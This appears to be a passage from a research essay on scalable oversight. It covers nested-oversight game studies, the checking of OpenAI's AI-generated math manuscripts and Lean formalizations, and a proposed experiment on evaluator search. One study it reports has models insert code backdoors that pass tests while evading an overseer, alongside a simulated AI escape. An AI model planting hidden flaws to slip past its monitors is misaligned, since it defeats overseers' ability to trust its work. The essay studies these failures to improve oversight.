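P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

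Here the gap is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. With a gap of 400, the overseer wins one game in 11.

They then plotted these game ratings against general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. From the fitted lines they estimated how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each succeed together only 49% of the time. The last column shows the estimated success rate with the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

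| Game | Opponent's skill as models improve | Overseer's skill as models improve | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | Rises steeply | Rises slowly | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by an AI | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

Oversight was likely to succeed only in debate, and its success rate fell further when the system under oversight was stronger. The code game is the closest to the evaluators discussed here. In it, a model had to insert a backdoor that the overseer would not notice, and the code had to pass the normal tests but fail on an input the model chose. More capable models won more often mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The overseers'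 low success rate is therefore weak evidence that stronger models hide flaws better, especially as Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to people.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo scores to measure search instead of ability. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in computation, because the best of ten attempts beats an eleventh in ten cases out of eleven if someone can identify the best attempt. A 400-point gap in ability is measured on a different scale, so this result doesn't show that ten times as many checks can make up for it. Engels and colleagues varied which model acted as overseer, but not how many times it checked.

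### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than people could quickly check. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each family counts as one result, the collection took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours.

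Human review was slower. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

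Errors can spread in such a collection because the results depend on one another. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two other unconfirmed results from the release. If each of the three proofs independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be only about 73%.

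#### What computers have checked

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, roughly 42% of the collection's main results have Lean formalizations. Infobae gave the same figure on 29 November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not verified. One of these, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, remained unverified in late November, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times report. A specialist said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

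The most prominent formalized result is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. An outsider repeated the Lean check. Leech and colleagues add that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation.

Other formalizations cover less than the results in their manuscripts. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript that requires a two-dimensional object and a Lean statement that omits this condition. The omission is noted in OpenAI's documentation. For another family, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists Lean code for only four of nine manuscripts, and that code covers only supporting lemmas.

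The same problem affected the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion that OpenAI announced in September. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code doesn't faithfully translate the written proof, so it can't certify that proof. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs.

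Formal statements often contain mistakes even when people write them carefully. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalized and reviewed 50 published theorems, then had AI models audit each one three times. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations and missing assumptions in seven of the published papers. This small search found errors that human reviewers had missed, and people could confirm each one.

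If a computer checks the logic of a large formal proof, people may also need to read only a small part of it, however long the rest is. In one project about Brownian motion, the main theorem depended on 227 definitions and results, and a tool described in *LeanReviewBench* selected 14 of them to be checked for meaning.

#### Three proofs that people could not read in full

A later case shows how fast checking can be when a complete formal proof exists. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with about 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof using several independent proof checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s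 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, took about two weeks to assess. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists confirmed that roughly a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

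Formalization doesn't have to take longer than discovery. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours formalizing and verifying it. For such results, the evaluator needs a proof checker and people who can confirm the statement, so it doesn't need to match the policy's search. But more than half of the October results still lack formal proofs, so this method doesn't yet cover everything the model can produce.

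Repeated AI checks of an informal proof can still miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves. Twelve independent rounds of checks by three strong AI systems found nothing wrong in an early draft. A specialized checking tool, OSVerify, then found an error, although it ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, all of them would miss it only 7% of the time. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. The tool's developers selected and reported these cases, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms.

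### The missing experiment

The studies above vary the policy's search, the number of checks or the overseer's ability. None varies the policy's search and an independent evaluator's search separately and then counts the flaws that survive both.

Researchers could do this with programming problems that have very thorough tests, or with mathematical claims that have reliable formal proofs or disproofs. The policy would draw 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts at each problem and submit the one its own scorer ranks highest. The evaluator would then run 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 checks on the submitted answer, without seeing the policy's scores. For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers would measure

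surviving flaws = share of submitted answers that are flawed × (1 − hit rate)

Researchers would also need to hold the false-alarm rate fixed, for example at 5%. They could use expert descriptions of the known flaws to check whether the evaluator rejected an answer for the right reason.

The useful result would be how many checks, n, the evaluator needs to keep surviving flaws below a chosen limit as the policy's number of attempts, N, grows. If n grows in proportion to N^c, then c shows how quickly the evaluator's search must grow relative to the policy's. With c = 0.5, a policy search 100 times larger needs only ten times as many checks. With c above 1, the number of checks must grow faster than the number of attempts. If no number of checks is enough, the evaluator is missing flaws that more searching won't find. Repeating the experiment with a policy scorer from a different model family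 would show how much the result depends on shared mistakes. To compare evaluator budgets under equal pressure, the researchers would also train a separate policy against each budget and test it again on new problems.

The first part of this experiment doesn't require new solutions or checks. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* already varied the numbers of solutions and checks independently by drawing repeated subsets from a pool of 200 solutions with 50 checks each. It used the checks to choose an answer, but had no separate evaluator to judge that choice. The researchers could split each solution's checks into two groups of 25, using one group to select a solution as the policy would and the other to judge it as an evaluator would. This would give a first estimate of how much selection lowers the evaluator's hit rate.
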